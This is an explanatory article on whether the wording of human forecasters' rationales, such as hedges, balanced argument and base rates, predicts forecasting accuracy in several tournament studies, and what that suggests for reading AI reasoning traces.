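# What the language of accurate human forecasters suggests about reading AI reasoning

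## Forecasting tournaments and the measurement of language

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they give an answer. A reader deciding how far to trust the answer may notice that the reasoning is full of words like "perhaps" and "however". Those words might be a reason to trust the answer more, if they come with a careful weighing of the evidence, or less, if they come with reasoning that is making no progress.

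Psychologists have studied a similar question about people. Much of their evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, in which hundreds or thousands of people put probabilities on future events and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Many forecasters add a rationale, a short written explanation of the probability, so researchers can check whether particular writing habits go with accuracy. They can't do this with most expert writing, because nobody ever establishes whether the judgment in it was good.

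### Foxes and hedgehogs

The idea that small words might identify a good forecaster owes a lot to the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For almost 20 years, Tetlock asked experts to rate how likely three possible outcomes of a political or economic event were, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. For example, the outcomes might be that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

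Dan Gardner and Tetlock summed up the results in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011). About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made roughly 28,000 predictions. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple algorithms that always predicted more of the same.

Tetlock sorted the experts into two overlapping groups that differed in accuracy, and named them after Isaiah Berlin's hedgehog, which knows one big thing, and fox, which knows many. Hedgehogs applied one favourite analytical tool everywhere, often called things "certain" or "impossible", and were more likely to say "moreover" than "however". Foxes drew on many tools and sources, were happy to say "maybe", and used "although", "but" and "however" throughout their explanations. Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing,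 while foxes did better and sometimes beat the algorithms too, though not by much. The groups did not differ in political ideology, qualifications or access to classified information.

This result describes people's habits over many predictions. The words were one sign of a broader style of thinking, and the groups overlapped, so a "however" in a single forecast would have been weak evidence about its accuracy.

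### Scoring a forecast

A much larger test followed from 2011 to 2015, when IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Five teams of researchers competed, each with its own pool of forecasters, and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its records contain 424,764 rationales on 498 questions, according to *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

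Tournament questions need a deadline and an outcome that nobody can dispute. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, give this example: "Will the United Kingdom (UK) leave the European Union (EU) before 1 November 2019?" In ACE, questions stayed open for weeks or months, and forecasters could enter a probability at any point and revise it as news came in. The organisers encouraged rationales but did not require them. The 55,463 rationales that Karvetski, Huang and colleagues analysed had a median length of 35 words.

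The standard way to score a probability is the Brier score. For a yes/no question it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster answered the Brexit question with a probability of 20%. Britain was still a member on 1 November 2019, so the outcome is 0 and the score is (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04. A forecast of 80% would have scored 0.64.

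A score of 0.04 may only mean that the question was easy. To allow for this, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues compare each forecast with the local crowd median, the middle value of the preceding 11 forecasts from different people. If that median was 40%, the crowd's Brier score is 0.16, and subtracting the forecaster's 0.04 gives a difference of 0.12. A positive difference means the forecaster beat the crowd. If Britain had left in October, the forecaster would have scored 0.64 and the crowd 0.36, a difference of −0.28.

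Squaring the gap also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting site Metaculus describes a naive alternative in which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the correct outcome. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect 0.58 points for saying 70% and 0.70 points for saying 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, the same person can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honest probabilities "proper". Forecasters in a tournament with a proper rule have no reason to leave doubt out of their numbers, and probably little reason to leave it out of their rationales.

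### One forecast or one forecaster

Researchers use these scores to measure accuracy at two levels. Forecast-level accuracy is how good a single forecast was, usually relative to other people's forecasts on the same question, as with the difference of 0.12 above. Forecaster-level accuracy is how good one person's forecasts were on average over many questions. To calculate it, researchers standardize each person's score on each question. If the average Brier score on a question is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a forecaster who scored 0.10 gets +1 for that question. They then average each person's standardized scores over a season, leaving out people who gave rationales on fewer than ten questions.

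Luck matters far more for a single forecast. Suppose each event in a set has a 10% chance of happening, and a well-calibrated forecaster says 10% every time while an overconfident one says 0%. Nine times out of ten, the event does not happen, and the overconfident forecaster scores a perfect 0 against 0.01 for the well-calibrated one. When the event does happen, the overconfident forecaster scores 1 and the well-calibrated one scores 0.81. The well-calibrated forecaster has the better average over the whole set, 0.09 against 0.10, but anyone judging by a single event would pick the wrong forecaster nine times out of ten.

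So the same feature of a text will usually look more closely related to accuracy in season averages than in single forecasts. These studies report the relation as a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Its square gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common. In the 2026 study, for instance, the main text score correlated at 0.19 with forecast-level accuracy (about 4% shared variation) and at 0.51 with forecaster-level accuracy (about 26%).

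A correlation between language and accuracy across forecasters mostly helps readers decide which of several people to listen to. Someone reading a single AI answer has the harder task of judging whether that answer is right.

### Turning text into numbers

The simplest method is to count words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a program that compares each word of a text with a dictionary sorted into psychological categories and reports the percentage of words in each category. In the 2015 version, the "tentative" category has 178 entries, including "maybe" and "perhaps" (Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues, 2015, *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2015*). A text's tentativeness is the share of its words that match this list of hedges, which are words and phrases that weaken a claim.

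Pennebaker and colleagues found that tentative words made up an average of 2.52% of words across six kinds of text, with 1.74% in *New York Times* articles and 3.06% in everyday speech. Part of any difference in tentativeness may therefore come from how formal the writing is. The measure is also unstable on short texts. A single "perhaps" in a 35-word rationale gives 2.9%, which is above the overall average. The count doesn't reflect what a hedge applies to, so "perhaps the vote slips to Tuesday" and "perhaps this whole argument is wrong" each add one.

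Integrative complexity is meant to measure the structure of an argument instead. Its two components are differentiation, which means recognising more than one legitimate perspective or dimension, and integration, which means drawing connections between them. *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual*, first printed in 1992, sets out a scale from 1 to 7. A text with neither component gets 1. A text that lays out at least two perspectives without connecting them gets 3. A text that connects them, for example by identifying a trade-off, gets 5, and one that gives a general principle explaining how they interact gets 7. Even scores are for texts in between, where the structure is only implicit.

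Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues illustrate the scale with two rationales for a question in a 2019 IARPA tournament about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September of that year. One forecaster pointed to short-range launches in May, wrote that the country "has no fear when it comes to testing their missiles", and expected another test as a show of independence. Every point in this rationale supports the same forecast, and it scored 1.5.

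Another forecaster described a cycle of sanctions, provocation and aid. With the US president busy elsewhere, North Korea might feel forgotten and return to the tactics of 2017, when missile tests had brought him to the negotiating table. However, too much attention could cause trouble with China. The forecaster concluded that a launch was possible but "not exceedingly likely". This rationale scored 4 for complexity. It is about twice as long as the one that scored 1.5, and longer texts tend to get higher complexity scores, so researchers have to check that the score measures more than length.

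A program called AutoIC produced both scores from words and phrases. This is a compromise, because Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003) insist in *Assessing Integrative Complexity at a Distance* that integrative complexity concerns how a person thinks, whatever the vocabulary. Human coders may treat "on the other hand" as a hint that a passage deserves a 3, but the phrase is neither necessary nor sufficient for that score. AutoIC also agrees with trained coders much better on whole documents than on single paragraphs, and most rationales are no longer than a paragraph.

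AutoIC gives separate scores for two kinds of complexity, which correspond closely to Tetlock's "however" and "moreover". Dialectical complexity measures how far a text weighs considerations that point to different conclusions, and elaborative complexity measures how far it gathers considerations that support one conclusion. The rationale about North Korea's fearlessness is mostly elaborative, since the May launches, the lack of fear and the wish to show independence are all reasons to expect another test. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues expected only dialectical complexity to go with accuracy, because geopolitical forecasters are more often overconfident than underconfident, and other research had linked dialectical complexity to lower confidence and elaborative complexity to higher confidence.

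A forecaster can weigh both sides at length and still ignore how often such events happen. Researchers therefore look for a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that can supply a base rate. Two more rationales for the missile question show the difference. One forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's motives: "When Kim feels ignored he goes to great lengths to get the attention". Another noted that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017.

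A forecaster can easily turn the observation about 2017 into a base rate. Almost six three-month periods passed without a launch between the end of 2017 and June 2019. For an event that has not occurred in six trials, Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule of thumb, gives a probability of (0 + 1)/(6 + 2), or about 12%. The estimate depends on which past cases the forecaster counts, and adding 2017, which had several tests, would raise it. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues acknowledge that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes be more accurate than a base rate from a crude comparison class.

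To find comparison classes automatically, the researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. For each of 100 questions, they chose one rationale with a comparison class and one without, so that the model would not treat a topic word such as "gold" as a sign of a base rate. Words like "year", "last", "average" and "between" were useful, and the model estimates the probability that a rationale contains a comparison class. One of the researchers graded more than 300 other rationales without seeing the model's output, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.52. That is high enough to compare large groups of rationales, but the model can easily misjudge a single one, since people also write "last year" when they have no base rate in mind.

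### Rationales and reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text an AI model writes while working, before its final answer. Recent models separate it from the answer with special tags, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes. All the measures above can be applied to a trace as easily as to a rationale, but it is less clear whether the results mean the same thing, because the two kinds of text are produced differently.

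Forecasters write rationales for other people. Members of ACE teams had to justify their forecasts to each other, and participants in the 2019 tournament could read one another's rationales. Some ACE forecasters worked alone, so the pressure of an audience varied. But even they were writing explanations, and the tournament data do not include the false starts that came before them.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) explains that developers usually reward a trace for leading to a correct final answer, which does not guarantee that the trace validly derives that answer. The reward also does not depend on how clear the trace is. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), several people who were asked to look for errors in traces complained that the text was too long and had no summary. Some could not follow the path from premises to conclusions once the trace contained branches and self-corrections.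 *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) points out that a trace may also leave out things that influenced the answer.

The nearest AI counterpart to a forecaster's rationale is therefore probably the explanation in the final answer, which the model writes for the user. The trace is more like scratch paper. A forecaster whose rationale contains a "however" chose to leave it in for readers. In a trace, the same word might introduce a serious counterargument, mark an arithmetic correction, or begin another attempt at the same step, and a dictionary count doesn't distinguish these uses.

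Studies of AI reasoning also tend to rely on a different measure, because many of them use questions with right or wrong answers. They often report an AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. If answers with fewer hedges rank higher, an AUROC of 0.65 means that the correct answer ranks above the wrong one in 65 of every 100 such pairs.

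## The 2020 study of an online forecasting site and company analysts

In Tetlock's study of a few hundred experts, foxes said "maybe" more often than hedgehogs did. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, used software to look for a similar pattern in writing from a public forecasting website with more than 23,000 users. The better forecasters on the site hedged more. But when the researchers looked at analysts' forecasts of company earnings, the more accurate forecasts contained less hedging.

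### Two sets of forecasts

The website was Good Judgment Open, where users give probabilities for world events and can add a rationale. Zong and colleagues collected every yes/no question that had closed before 9 April 2019, a total of 441 questions with 426,909 forecasts. They kept only forecasts with rationales that were in English, longer than ten words and not mostly quotation, and they excluded anyone who had written fewer than five such rationales. That left 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people. In one, a user gave a 5% chance that Kim Jong Un would visit Seoul before October 2019, because no North Korean leader had been there since the partition of Korea.

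Users choose which questions to answer, so the researchers standardized Brier scores within each question before ranking people by their average standardized score. They compared the top 500 with the bottom 500 and left out the 1,284 people in between. Some people had written over 1,000 rationales, so the researchers averaged each language measure for each person before comparing the groups.

These results concern each forecaster's overall accuracy. The researchers also wanted to know whether language could identify a single person's more accurate forecasts. They judged yes/no questions too coarse for that, so they turned to forecasts of earnings per share (a company's profit divided by its number of shares), which can miss by a little or a lot.

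These forecasts came from notes that analysts at the research firm CFRA wrote between 2014 and 2018. After the researchers dropped analysts with fewer than 100 forecasts, they had 16,044 notes on 1,135 companies, from just 19 analysts. They measured the error relative to what the company really earned:

Forecast error = |estimate − actual| / |actual|

An estimate of $2.20 for a company that earned $2.00 has an error of 0.10. The researchers standardized errors within each analyst to compare an analyst's good forecasts with the same person's bad ones. They then compared the 4,000 most accurate notes with the 4,000 least accurate.

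### What the better forecasters wrote

The study measures hedging in two ways. One is tentativeness, the LIWC word count. The other uses a neural network that labels whole sentences as uncertain or not. The network gave 0.99 out of 1 to a sentence beginning "It seems unlikely that the court would", and 0.05 to a flat assumption that Nicola Sturgeon "will not set a date" for a second Scottish independence referendum. The network therefore responds to how a claim is worded, so a confident sentence about a doubtful event counts as certain.

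The table gives the direction of each difference. Running 30 tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce one or two false positives, so the researchers also applied a stricter threshold of 5% divided by the number of tests. A dagger marks the differences that pass it.

| Measure | Top 500 forecasters, against bottom 500 | Accurate analyst notes, against inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain sentences | more † | fewer † |
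| Tentative words | more † | no clear difference |
| Words about the past | more | more † |
| Words about the present and future | fewer † | fewer † |
| Emotional language | weaker † | fewer negative words †, more positive words |
| Reading difficulty | harder † | not tested |
| Quotations | more † | not tested |
| Pronouns | fewer † | no clear difference |
| Verbs | fewer † | fewer † |
| Nouns | more | more |
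| Numbers | more † | more |

The entries for reading difficulty and pronouns need qualification. The study used two formulas for reading difficulty, and only one gave a result that passed the stricter threshold. The top forecasters used fewer pronouns overall but slightly more first-person ones, such as "I" and "my".

The table omits effect sizes because the study reports hardly any. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of ways to identify skilled forecasters, notes that the study reports significance tests but no correlations. With 500 people in each group, a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to pass the stricter threshold. That gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56, which would be nearly useless for judging one person. The real gaps may well be larger, but leaving out the middling forecasters also makes them look larger than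 they would be in the whole population.

Length is the exception, as rationales from the top group averaged 69 words (counting punctuation marks), against 47 in the bottom group, and 18.5% of them ran to at least 100 words, against 8.3%. Kotamraju and Blanco (2021), in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, found something similar for single forecasts on the same site. They read 400 rationales by hand, half from correct forecasts and half from wrong ones. Of the rationales for wrong forecasts, 78% were under 20 words, compared with 65% for correct forecasts, and 62.5% gave no logical argument, compared with 47.5%. All 400 came from days on which the researchers' own prediction model got the question wrong, so they may not be typical.

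Data from the same paper point to a problem with the result on words about the past. Forecasting gets easier as a question nears its deadline. In Kotamraju and Blanco's test data, a weighted vote of recent forecasts was right on 72% of days in the first quarter of the time a question was open and 88% in the last. People who forecast late therefore tend to score better, and they also have more past events to write about. Zong and colleagues don't describe any adjustment for the date of a forecast, so part of the link between skill and past-focused language may just reflect timing. Timing is a poor explanation for the hedging, though, because people who forecast late have less to be unsure about.

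### The opposite result for analysts

Zong and colleagues suggest that their two hedging results could both be true, because skilled forecasters may express more uncertainty than unskilled ones while each individual is still more accurate when more certain. To check this, they compared the 19 analysts and found that those who wrote a larger share of uncertain sentences had smaller average errors, with a rank correlation of −0.24. But with 19 people, a correlation needs to be about twice that size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. They acknowledge that the sample is very small and that they did not adjust for some analysts covering less predictable companies.

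Some companies are harder to forecast than others, which is also a problem for the comparison of notes. Standardizing within each analyst removes differences between analysts, but not between the companies that one analyst covers. If a company's profits swing from year to year, an analyst will naturally hedge when writing about it and will also make larger errors, even if hedging has nothing to do with the quality of the analyst's thinking.

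The error formula makes this worse, because it inflates any miss on a company that came close to breaking even. One analyst expected the chemicals company Olin to earn $1.63 a share in 2015, but the company lost one cent a share. That gives an error of 164, or 16,400%. Companies near break-even are often in trouble, which could be why the inaccurate notes contained more negative words.

The reversal also depends on how hedging is measured. It appears in the share of uncertain sentences, but the count of tentative words did not differ significantly between accurate and inaccurate notes. I wouldn't dismiss the result altogether, because someone reading a single note may not care whether the hedging reflects a difficult company or a shaky argument. Either way, uncertain sentences were a mild warning that the number might be wrong.

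### Predicting skill from text alone

The researchers next trained classifiers to tell good forecasters from bad ones using only their writing. Each classifier used all of a person's rationales, about a dozen on average, joined into one text without the probabilities or outcomes. The simplest classifiers were logistic regressions on word counts or on the measures in the table above. The most complex was BERT, a language model that the researchers trained further on the rationales. Each test used equal numbers of good and bad forecasters, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

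| Input or model | Top 100 against bottom 100 | Top 500 against bottom 500 | Top 1,000 against bottom 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, readability, emotion, parts of speech | 66.0% | 59.3% | 57.4% |
| Uncertainty, quotation, focus on past or future | 69.0% | 65.5% | 61.0% |
| Single words and word pairs | 69.5% | 69.2% | 64.8% |
| BERT | 74.5% | 69.7% | 65.1% |

The last column is the most realistic because it covers nearly everyone in the data. Its best result is about 15 points better than guessing. The handful of measures for uncertainty, quotation and time did better than length and grammar in every column, so the classifiers were not relying only on how much people wrote.

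The researchers trained a version of the model on three-word sequences, counting punctuation marks as words, to see which phrases distinguished the two groups. "It seems unlikely", "it is likely" and sequences containing "however" or "according to" were associated with the top group, and "it will be", "there will be" and "will continue to" with the bottom group.

Some of this accuracy may come from the subject matter. The researchers put different people in the training and test sets, but both sets had answered the same questions. A classifier could learn that people who used a certain phrase about a politician were wrong, then recognise that phrase in other people's rationales. One sequence associated with the bottom group was "the west" followed by a full stop, which looks more like a topic than a habit of thought.

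The test on company earnings was stricter because the classifiers were trained on notes from 2014 to 2016 and tested on notes from 2018 about companies they had not seen. BERT was right 64% to 71% of the time, depending on how many notes the test included, while the language measures alone were right 55% to 59% of the time.

A further experiment tested whether a single rationale was enough to identify better forecasters. The researchers split all 2,284 forecasters into a better and a worse half, trained BERT on everything one set of people had written, and then used it to rank other people by their first rationale alone. Of the 100 people BERT ranked highest, 67 belonged to the better half. Ranking people by the Brier score of their first forecast found 62, and that score can't be calculated until the outcome is known. The five-person difference could easily be chance, but 67 is clearly better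 than the 50 expected from guessing.

A single Brier score is easy to beat, however, because so much of it is luck. In data from the Good Judgment Project, Atanasov and Himmelstein split each person's questions into two random halves and found that accuracy on the two halves correlated at 0.74. Text is therefore most useful for judging newcomers, who have no track record.

### Why better forecasters might hedge more

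Zong and colleagues interpret the hedging on Good Judgment Open as support for Tetlock's view that open-minded people, who tolerate ambiguity, make better predictions. But they did not measure open-mindedness. Studies that measured it with questionnaires found only a weak link with accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein list correlations of 0.10 and 0.15 in two samples and zero in a third. If hedging went with accuracy only because open-minded people hedge, it could not correlate with accuracy more strongly than open-mindedness does, although questionnaires are an imperfect measure of how people think.

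Tentative words may not be a sign of openness. *The Language of Creativity*, a study of how scientists and artists write, cites earlier research that linked tentative words to introversion. For people high in openness to experience, a related but broader kind of openness, it lists longer words and words about insight, but not tentative ones.

Words that set one consideration against another are better evidence for the open-mindedness reading. The top 500 used more comparison connectives, and experts in Tetlock's study who gave more balanced explanations were less overconfident. Atanasov and Himmelstein put that correlation at about 0.37.

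Education is another possible explanation. The top forecasters wrote longer sentences and harder prose, as one might expect of people with more schooling. The study has no data on education and its design doesn't rule this explanation out, but other evidence makes education unlikely to explain much. In the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, education correlated with accuracy at 0.13 among volunteers and 0.03 among paid online workers. An educated style should also lower the count of tentative words, which are rarer in formal writing. Scores on reasoning tests correlate more strongly with accuracy, mostly between 0.15 and 0.30, so general ability is a better candidate than schooling, though the study did not measure it either.

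The hedging might also come from harder questions. The researchers standardized the scores, so nobody could reach the top 500 just by picking easy questions, but that is the only explanation of the ranking the design rules out. They did not standardize the language. If good forecasters are drawn to questions where the evidence is balanced, while weaker ones prefer questions that look settled, the good forecasters would write "maybe" more often because of the questions they chose. Ruling this out would require comparing hedging among people who answered the same question.

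Hedges may also just restate the forecast. Someone who gives a probability of 30% will probably write "unlikely", and someone who gives 1% will write "will not". Zong and colleagues did not compare rationales that came with the same probability, so their results don't show whether a reader could learn anything from the hedges beyond the probability itself. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that, among 515 members of the Good Judgment Project who worked alone, those whose first forecasts were closer to 0% or 100% tended to be slightly more accurate, so skilled forecasters are not simply more timid.

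Privacy and licensing rules prevented Zong and colleagues from publishing the texts of the questions and reports, so they released only the identification numbers. Other researchers therefore cannot easily rerun the analysis with these checks. Tests on other tournaments have given mixed results. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found that tentative language was associated with greater accuracy in one dataset but not in a second. In the 2026 study by Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, forecasters who used speculative words such as "could" and "might" tended to be less accurate.

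## The 2022 study of US intelligence forecasting tournaments

The mixed result on tentative words comes from *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (2022), in which Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues analysed almost 97,000 rationales from two IARPA tournaments. They predicted that better forecasters would use comparison classes more and show more dialectical complexity. They also checked whether Zong and colleagues' findings held in other data.

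In one of the tournaments, the organisers had randomly chosen who received training and who worked in a team, so the researchers could test whether training and teamwork, which made people more accurate, also changed how they wrote. The figures below come from the study's manuscript, which has the earlier title *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*.

### Two tournaments

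The more recent tournament ran from May to November 2019 and had 399 questions, mostly about politics. IARPA provided forecasts from 537 people hired through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They worked individually but could read each other's forecasts and rationales.

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each forecast with a consensus forecast for the same question on the same day. This deals with most of the timing problem in the Good Judgment Open data, where people who forecast late could look more skilled than they were. After dropping short rationales and people with fewer than ten forecasts, the researchers had 27,507 rationales by 485 people.

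The other data came from the Good Judgment Project's four years in ACE and comprised 1,948 forecaster-years, with 69,263 rationales. A forecaster-year is one person's record over one year of the tournament. Someone who took part in all four years could count four times, so the data contain less independent information than records from 1,948 different people would.

In both tournaments, the researchers used only the first rationale each person wrote on each question. They averaged every language measure for each person, then correlated the averages with accuracy.

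### The comparison-class detector

Software for scoring complexity already existed, but the researchers had to build the random forest described earlier to detect comparison classes. To see how many examples it needed, they trained it on pairs of rationales from 5, 10, 20, 40 or 60 of the 100 questions and tested it on the questions left out. They repeated this 100 times at each size with different random selections. The AUROC rose with the number of examples, so they trained the final version on all 200 rationales.

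The detector's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with one researcher's blind grades, so the two shared about 27% of their variation. That is a fairly loose match, and it depends on a single grader. The researchers used the detector on ACE rationales but did not repeat the grading on them.

Averaging the scores over dozens of rationales reduces the effect of the detector's random mistakes, but it would not remove a bias towards long texts. A long rationale has more chances to include words such as "last", "average" or "between", whether or not it contains a base rate. In the 2019 data, each person's average comparison-class score correlated with their average word count at more than 0.70. The detector still did better than asking forecasters to tick a box if they had used a comparison class.

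### Which measures went with accuracy

| Measure | 2019 tournament | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Comparison class | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Integrative complexity | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words | 0.17 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Words about the past | 0.13 | positive |
| Word count | 0.12 | positive |
| Elaborative complexity | 0.11 | positive |
| Words about the future | −0.09 | negative |
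| Quotations, first-person pronouns | no clear link | positive |

Both predictions were correct in both tournaments, but the correlations are modest. If the measures are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.20 means that, of two forecasters, the one with the higher score is more accurate about 56% of the time. With a correlation of 0.32, this rises to about 60%.

Length doesn't seem to explain the main results. In both tournaments, only comparison class, integrative complexity and dialectical complexity correlated with accuracy significantly more strongly than word count did. A rough calculation for 2019 adjusts for length. If each measure correlated with word count at exactly 0.70, dialectical complexity would still correlate with accuracy at about 0.16 and comparison class at about 0.14, but elaborative complexity would fall to about 0.04. The low figure for elaborative complexity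 fits the original prediction that giving more reasons for one conclusion would not help.

As in the study by Zong and colleagues, better forecasters used more words about the past and fewer about the future. One sentence in the manuscript's discussion states the opposite, but the correlations and regression results are clear. The link with the past is one of the weaker ones, and the published abstract no longer lists it among the main findings.

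The correlations may be higher in ACE because it had a wider range of forecasters, which tends to raise correlations, so they don't necessarily show that the measures worked better there. In ACE's second year, untrained people working alone had an average standardized score of −0.17 and wrote 24 words per rationale, while superforecasters averaged 0.45 and wrote 60 words. Anything that distinguishes these groups will correlate with accuracy in the pooled data, even if it is useless for comparing people within a group. The 2019 figures avoid this problem because everyone worked under the same conditions, so they are probably a better guide to differences between ordinary forecasters.

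We can't infer much about a single forecast from either set of correlations. When Karvetski, Huang and colleagues applied the same detector to ACE in 2026, it correlated with forecaster-level accuracy at 0.28, the highest of any older text measure. No older measure had a correlation above 0.03 with forecast-level accuracy.

A question from the first year of ACE shows how good forecasting habits can lead to a bad score. It asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without such a death. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*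 (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that trained teams did worse on this question than untrained people working alone.

### Why tentative words stopped predicting accuracy

In 2019, tentative words were about as closely related to accuracy as comparison classes were. In ACE, they were barely related to accuracy. The researchers suggest that measures like this one may depend on a tournament's rules and incentives, but they don't test the idea.

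Part of the answer may be a filter that the study applied only to the 2019 data. The filter was meant to remove forecasts from the last days of a question, when everyone could see the outcome. It dropped every forecast for which the consensus had a Brier score of 0.0025 or less. On a yes/no question, this means the consensus had given a probability of at least 95% to what happened. The filter removed 41% of all forecasts.

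The filter could bias the results, because whether it keeps a forecast depends on the outcome. Suppose the consensus gives each of 100 events a 97% probability, and 97 of them happen. The filter drops those 97 and keeps the three surprises. A cautious forecaster who always says 80% does worse than the consensus over all 100 events, with an average Brier score of 0.058 against 0.029, but much better on the three surprises, with 0.64 against 0.94. The filter could therefore make caution look more valuable than it was, and cautious people probably use more tentative words. The manuscript gives no correlations without the filter, so it is hard to know how much this matters.

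The same filter may have strengthened the link between dialectical complexity and accuracy, since other research associates dialectical complexity with lower confidence. But dialectical complexity, unlike tentative words, also predicted accuracy in ACE, which had no such filter.

The forecasters also differed. ACE required a bachelor's degree, while the 2019 forecasters were paid online workers. Most ACE forecasters had also received training, which lowered their use of tentative words.

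### What training changed

According to Mellers and colleagues, the organisers randomly assigned people in the first two years of ACE to training or no training, and to working alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes. Its probability module taught people to look for comparison classes, average estimates from several sources, and watch for overconfidence and the habit of seeking only supporting evidence.

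Training improved accuracy in both years, and the benefit remained after adjusting for when people made their forecasts and how often they updated them.

The table shows the changes that Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues estimated over all four years. Superforecasters were also trained and worked in teams, so their column shows the difference beyond the effects of training and teamwork. The language figures from the "comparison class" row down are adjusted for word count.

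| | Training | Working in a team | Being a superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (standardized score) | +0.09 | +0.18 | +0.23 |
| Words per rationale | +15.9 | +8.5 | +25.7 |
| Comparison class (0 to 1) | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Dialectical complexity (1 to 7) | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Tentative words (percentage points) | −0.41 | +0.19 | −0.13 |
| Words about the future (percentage points) | −0.18 | −0.28 | −0.18 |
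| "I", "me", "my" (percentage points) | −0.14 | +0.46 | +0.36 |
| Informal words (percentage points) | +0.06 | +0.11 | +0.16 |
| Web links per rationale | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.16 |

Training made people more accurate and their writing slightly less tentative. For a 50-word rationale by someone working alone, the estimates imply about 5.3% tentative words without training and 4.9% with it, a difference of one word in every five rationales. Both figures are about twice the average that Pennebaker and colleagues found across ordinary kinds of text, so trained forecasters still hedged a lot.

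Mellers and colleagues found that training also reduced overconfidence. Trained people's probabilities matched the frequency of events slightly better, while their rationales contained slightly fewer words like "maybe". That drop is the opposite of what one would expect if tentative words were a direct sign of good judgment. Trained people may have used fewer of these words because they had learned to put their doubt into the number. Someone who writes "two launches in ten years, so about 20%" has less need for "perhaps" than someone who is guessing at a leader's mood.

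Citing base rates may also lower the percentage of tentative words, even if the writer removes none of them, because the dates and figures add to the total word count.

Training changed how people approached the questions, and the change in wording may have been a by-product, so deleting hedges would not necessarily improve a forecast.

The training told people to use comparison classes, so the rise in their use is less informative than it looks. The manuscript calls the increase strong, although the score rose by only about 0.02, from about 0.20, for rationales of the same length, and by about 0.04 when the effect of longer rationales is included. Some of that increase could come from people using the vocabulary they had just learned.

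These results also don't amount to a clean experiment. The organisers assigned people to conditions at random, but the researchers could only study the language of those who chose to write, and the conditions affected how many did. In the second year, each combination of training and teamwork started with at least 200 people. Among those working alone, 53 untrained and 39 trained people wrote enough rationales to qualify, compared with 87 untrained and 102 trained people in teams. The people who kept writing without an audience may have been unusual to begin with.

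This is not a serious worry for accuracy, since Mellers and colleagues found the same benefits in a much larger share of the participants, but there is no similar check for language. The manuscript also gives no margins of error for the language estimates. They come from LASSO, a kind of regression that shrinks weak effects towards zero and often removes them, but an effect it keeps is not necessarily statistically significant.

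### Superforecasters were a selected group

After the first year, the organisers picked the top 2% of forecasters (60 people) as superforecasters and put them into five elite teams of 12. They added more in later years.

These people differed from the rest in many ways. They had training, a record of accuracy, and unusually good teammates. They were also far more active, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question in the second year, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Any of these differences might explain a feature of their writing.

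Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, tried to separate the effect of the elite teams from the skill of their members. They compared people who had just qualified for an invitation with people who had just missed one. The two groups should have been almost equally skilled, so a sudden jump in accuracy the following year would suggest that the invitation itself had an effect.

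The study found a jump of 0.265 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.035, even though it counted people who had declined the invitation. Some of those who were not invited worked alone, so part of the jump may come from joining any team. Still, it is about as large as the 0.23 in the table above. Much of what looks like superforecasters' special talent could come from working with other very good forecasters, and the same may be true of the way they write.

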